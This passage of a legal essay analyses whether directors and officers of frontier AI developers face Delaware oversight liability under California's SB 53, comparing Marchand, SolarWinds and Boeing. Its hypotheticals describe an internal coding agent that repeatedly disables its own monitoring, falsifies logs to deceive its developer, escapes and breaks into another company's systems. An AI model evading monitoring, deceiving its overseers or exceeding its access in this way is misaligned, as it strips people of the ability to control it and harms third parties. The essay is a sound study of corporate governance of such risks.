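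SolarWinds is a harder case because the risk there was a kind of safety risk. Hackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The stockholders' suit, Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle, failed in the Court of Chancery in 2022, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that the lower court accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for online service providers. The complaint still failed because it did not show that the directors had let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith. Weak reporting between a board committee and the full board did not amount to a failure to attempt reporting.

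The court left open the possibility that directors could be liable for a risk that involved no legal violation, but only in what it called an "extreme hypothetical". Mass death from an escaped AI model might qualify if the directors had clear warning of it, but a stockholder would do better not to rely on that argument.

A deliberate violation of law is a much stronger basis for a suit. In Stone, the Delaware Supreme Court quoted examples of bad faith that include acting with intent to violate positive law. This applies even when breaking the law is profitable. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to monitor every internal agent, the monitoring costs $200 million a year, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. Paying the penalty might be cheaper, but a board that voted to stop the monitoring for that reason would be choosing to break the law, and the business judgement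 rule would not protect the vote.

The board can lawfully save the cost of monitoring by having management amend the framework, publish the change as SB 53 requires, and then stop monitoring. The result for safety is the same as if the company had stopped while the framework still required monitoring, but for purposes of the oversight duty, the board has made a business decision about a risk instead of tolerating a violation.

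### What the statutes change for misalignment

Suppose a laboratory's engineers found in 2024 that an internal coding agent sometimes switched off its own monitoring. No frontier AI law would have applied, whether they fixed the fault, kept watch on it or ignored it. If the agent later caused a large loss, the directors could have relied on Citigroup.

If engineers at a large frontier developer make the same discovery in 2027, the company faces several legal questions. The table uses SB 53's rules.

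| Question | Legal duty | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent contribute to harm on the statutory scale? | Assess the risk as the framework provides | Staff skip an assessment that the framework requires |
| How does the company manage agents like this? | Describe it in the framework | The framework omits models that evade oversight |
| Has anyone assessed the risk? | Send Cal OES a summary | The company leaves a completed assessment out of its summary |
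| Does the framework specify a response? | Comply with it | A manager keeps the agent running when the framework requires staff to suspend it |
| Did the agent deceive its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk? | Report it within 15 days | Staff find false logs and tell nobody outside the company |
| What has the company told the public? | Avoid materially false or misleading statements | The company claims to monitor every agent, and does not |

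A director can ask each of these questions without knowing how a neural network works, though they do not include whether the agent is safe enough. Meson makes the same point about AI in general, that the oversight duty tests the board's process and documents, not its technical skill.

The statutes therefore move part of the problem from business risk, as in Citigroup, to legal compliance, as in Marchand. A company may still accept the risk that an agent will do damage. But once the law requires the company to assess that risk, summarise it or respond to it in a set way, failing to do so is a violation of law. A board that never asks whether the company is meeting these duties has no information about its legal compliance, which was the complaint against Blue Bell's directors in Marchand.

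The strength of the comparison with Blue Bell depends on how central SB 53 is to the business. For a company that sells little except access to frontier models, SB 53 is one of the few laws that address its main product directly. But SB 53 is a light regime. Food regulators inspect factories, and aviation regulators decide whether an aircraft may fly, while Cal OES does neither for AI models. A judge might doubt that a disclosure law with a $1 million penalty is mission-critical. However, a law's importance probably depends on what it protects as well as on the penalty. In Marchand, the Delaware Supreme Court emphasised that Blue Bell could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream to be safe, and much the same is true of a company whose customers give its AI agents access to their networks.

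A conglomerate might not be able to defeat an oversight claim by arguing that frontier models are only one of its many products. AmerisourceBergen, a large drug distributor, faced an oversight claim over an illegal repackaging business in a subsidiary, and the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in 2020 even though the subsidiary was a small part of the group.

### The argument of "The Ungovernable Machine"

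*The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School essay, makes the fullest argument for applying the oversight duty to AI that acts against its developer's wishes. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, a term it limits to AI systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms by which they improve, get better at making such changes over time, and do so with little human approval.

According to the essay, such systems are hard to oversee because companies build them that way. Engineers turn off permanent logs to gain speed, remove human approval of changes, or let a model deploy its own code. Because monitoring is expensive, the essay treats these as economic choices and as evidence that the failure of oversight is deliberate. If so, a board that never required reports on logging and approval may have let the company remove the board's own means of oversight.

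The argument has a gap here, because bad faith depends on what the directors knew, and an engineer's decision to disable a log shows only what the engineer knew. Deliberately saving on monitoring is also the kind of trade-off that the business judgement rule protects, unless a law requires the monitoring. The essay partly accepts this, conceding that a governance failure alone does not amount to bad faith, and that the strong case is one where somebody told the directors that a design choice would make the system impossible to monitor and they went ahead anyway.

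Its practical advice follows from SolarWinds. General counsel, the company's chief lawyer, should present the controllability of these systems to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, not as a business risk. This is good advice at a company that SB 53 covers, but the legal duty depends on whether a statute applies, not on whether the company calls the project a compliance matter or "operational efficiency." The label matters mainly as evidence of what the directors understood.

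The essay also suggests that a mid-sized logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own code might be a cleaner test case than a frontier laboratory. That seems wrong on the essay's own reasoning, since it later concedes that a suit against a company below SB 53's threshold could not allege a statutory violation. Without one, the logistics company looks much more like SolarWinds than Blue Bell.

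The essay also gets some details wrong. It cites the SolarWinds decision under the wrong name and docket number; the case is Bingle, C.A. No. 2021-0494-SG. It describes penalties under SB 53 as coming from Cal OES, but only the Attorney General can seek them, as Sarah Abrams, an insurance claims executive, notes in her article on the act. It treats self-improvement experiments as covered by the reports to Cal OES, but the developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes. These errors don't undermine the essay's central claim that SB 53 and Delaware's oversight duty apply to the same boards.

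### The case for a wider duty

Some writers would apply the oversight duty to AI safety even where no statute covers it. Meson argues that the decision to build or deploy AI itself triggers the duty, and that the duty grows with the system's importance to the company. The Safra Center thinks a risk that no binding law covers could still be mission-critical if the company relies heavily on the system, the risk is widespread, and non-binding rules point to a duty to act.

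The best argument for this view is that Marchand and Boeing were about people dying. Blue Bell's directors had to monitor food safety because unsafe food kills customers, and it would be odd if that duty depended on whether the legislature had regulated listeria. A laboratory whose own researchers think its next model might escape and cause mass casualties faces a risk at least as grave. Caremark's reporting system was never limited to legal matters, and in Marchand the Delaware Supreme Court said directors must also monitor the company's "operational viability".

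Both industries were among the most heavily regulated in the country, so neither case shows what a court would do without that regulation. SolarWinds comes closest to testing this, and the directors won even though the court accepted that the risk was central. "The Ungovernable Machine" calls safety and controllability only "a plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment and notes that no court has ruled that they qualify.

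Voluntary standards do not fill the gap. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that cannot enforce it. Meson describes the framework as mandatory in effect because customers, insurers and regulators expect it. That may be true commercially, but a board that rejects a voluntary standard for stated reasons has made a business decision. The standard is more useful as evidence of what a reasonable reporting system looks like, though a court could find a system reasonable without it.

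A modest version of the wider duty seems right. Directors of a frontier developer should have some regular way to hear about loss of control, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the company is meeting its legal duties. Since the board must build that system for legal reasons anyway, whether safety alone would require it rarely matters. That question would matter most for developers the statutes don't cover, such as a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

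### When full compliance is not enough

The statutes mostly require companies to follow procedures and be candid, so a company can meet every one of these duties and still have a disaster. Suppose a developer's framework allows internal use of any model whose estimated chance of causing catastrophic harm in a year is below 2 per cent. Staff estimate 1.5 per cent for a new research agent. The company sends Cal OES an accurate summary, and the directors discuss it for an hour and let the work continue. The agent later escapes, and 60 people die as a result.

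The directors would probably not be liable under the oversight duty, though many people would think them reckless, because they had a monitoring system, read what it produced and broke no rule that they knew of. A stockholder would have to argue that running a 1.5 per cent risk of mass death is the extreme case that the SolarWinds court had in mind. That argument is reasonable, but no Delaware court has accepted one like it. The families of the dead could sue the company itself under ordinary injury law, where its compliance with SB 53 would not settle whether it was liable.

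Other statutes may narrow the gap. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is positive law like SB 53. Since the breaches of 2026, directors also know that a model can break into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. But laws against hacking generally punish intentional conduct by people, and it is uncertain whether a company violates them when its model acts against instructions.

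No reported decision appears to have applied the oversight duty to a misaligned model, and "The Ungovernable Machine" found that nobody had yet brought such a case. The lack of cases is weak evidence of what stockholders are doing, because they usually begin with a private demand for company records, which becomes public only if it is disputed.

### How the board's record changes the result

A stockholder preparing a suit can demand records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. Since a 2025 amendment, these are normally formal documents such as board minutes and the papers directors received. Informal discussions of safety, however careful, leave a board with little to show a judge. Lawyers at Weil Gotshal, in an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, concluded from the Boeing case that directors should document their oversight in a form they can produce.

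A hypothetical large frontier developer uses an unreleased coding agent internally. If an internal agent disables its own monitoring, the developer's framework requires staff to suspend it until the safety team has reviewed it. In February 2027 engineers find that the agent has disabled its monitoring 12 times, but the head of research keeps it running to meet a deadline. On 20 May the agent breaks into a cloud company's systems and destroys customer records, and the developer pays $300 million to settle the claims. The table gives three versions of what the board's records might contain.

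| Date | Board that asks questions | Board that nobody tells | Board that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | General counsel explains SB 53; a committee takes charge of it | No mention of SB 53 | General counsel explains SB 53 |
| 25 March | Committee reads the internal-use summary, which mentions the 12 cases, and asks whether staff suspended the agent | Discussion of revenue and hiring | Board receives the same summary and a note that the agent is still running in breach of the framework; no questions |
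| 8 April | Head of research assures the committee that the safety team has cleared the agent, which is false | Nothing on safety | Nothing on safety |

The directors who asked questions should win, although the agent did just as much damage. They had a system and followed up a warning, and an executive lied to them. Under Caremark, directors may assume that employees are honest unless they have reason to suspect otherwise. Their position would be weaker if they had asked for the safety team's written review on 8 April, never received it, and let the matter drop.

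The directors who did nothing face a serious risk of liability. They knew that SB 53 required the company to follow its framework and that the company was not following it, and the minutes show eight weeks without a response. If they had insisted on suspending the agent in March, the May break-in would not have happened, so the stockholder can connect their failure to the $300 million. These facts fit the ignored-warnings branch of Stone almost exactly, and the charter clause would not protect the directors.

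A board can have a bad faith problem even if nobody told it about SB 53. Blue Bell's directors had not received the warnings about listeria, and the court treated that as part of the evidence against them. "The Ungovernable Machine" is therefore too lenient when it concludes that a board that was told about SB 53 and ignored it "has a bad faith problem", but a board that counsel never told does not. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Liability for Regulatory Compliance Oversight* concludes that directors should actively seek information as well as wait for management to supply it.

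Much depends on what other reports the board received. If an audit committee received quarterly reports on the company's legal obligations, and general counsel left out SB 53 by mistake, the case resembles AmSouth, where a real reporting system failed in one place. If the board received no regular reports on legal compliance, it resembles Blue Bell. Directors of a frontier laboratory would also struggle to claim that they had never heard of the country's most prominent AI safety law, especially as SB 53 requires the company to share employees' anonymous safety reports with them every quarter. If those reports never came, a director might have been expected to ask why.

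Suppose instead that on 25 March the directors ask general counsel whether the agent breaches the framework. She advises that it does not, because the rule covers only agents that disable monitoring permanently and this one switched it off for a few minutes each time. Even if she is wrong and a court later fines the company, the directors would still have a strong defence, since Caremark's board also relied on legal advice about contracts that led to a guilty plea. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that such advice will often be available. It protects directors only if they honestly rely on it, so a board that shopped for a convenient opinion after its first lawyer gave an unwelcome one could lose that protection.

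Refusing reports is a poor strategy for directors, even though these examples suggest that those with the most information are the easiest to accuse of ignoring it. Abrams expects internal complaints and whistleblower reports under SB 53 to leave a paper trail that stockholders can use to make that accusation. But a board with no reporting system risks the same fate as Blue Bell's, and a board that receives a warning can protect itself fairly easily by asking a sensible question and checking the answer.

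### Officers

In two of the three versions, a stockholder might do better to sue the head of research than the directors. The head of research knew about the 12 cases and kept the agent running, and in the first version he also lied about it.

In its 2023 McDonald's decision, the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers, the senior executives who run a company, also owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned McDonald's head of human resources, amid allegations of sexual misconduct. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas of responsibility and report red flags to the board. A claim for breach of this duty still requires bad faith. Two years earlier, the same court had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers but let those against its directors proceed, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative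 Litigation*.

In an AI laboratory, an officer's duties depend heavily on their area of responsibility. A head of safety who finds that internal agents are suppressing alerts must report it upwards. The chief financial officer usually has no duty to look for such problems, but could hardly ignore a memo about them. General counsel's area includes telling the board which laws apply, so she is the likely defendant if nobody told the board. Under Meson's reading of the case, a chief compliance officer must also check that a monitoring programme works, not just certify that it exists.

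### Which developers are Delaware companies

A director's duties come from the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices or data centres are. "The Ungovernable Machine" describes the leading developers as almost all Delaware companies, which is roughly right but leaves out some important exceptions.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the business affects. This gives them more room to put safety ahead of revenue but does not release them from the oversight duty. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation, so the directors who matter most are Alphabet's, who also oversee search, advertising and much else. DeepMind's headquarters is in London, not California as the essay states, but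 SB 53's coverage does not depend on where a developer has its head office. Meta was a Delaware corporation in 2025, when the press reported that it was considering a move to Texas.

xAI is the clearest exception. Elon Musk set it up in Nevada, and SpaceX, which bought it in early 2026, moved its own incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Microsoft, which also trains large models, is a Washington corporation.

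Directors of these companies still cannot ignore SB 53, but a stockholder would have to sue them under different rules. In Nevada, directors owe damages only for a breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A 2025 Texas statute sets a similar test for listed companies and others that opt in. The directors who did nothing about the coding agent might well be liable even under those tests, since they knew that the company was violating SB 53. The board that nobody told would be much safer in Nevada or Texas than in Delaware, because directors can hardly violate a law knowingly if they have never heard of it.
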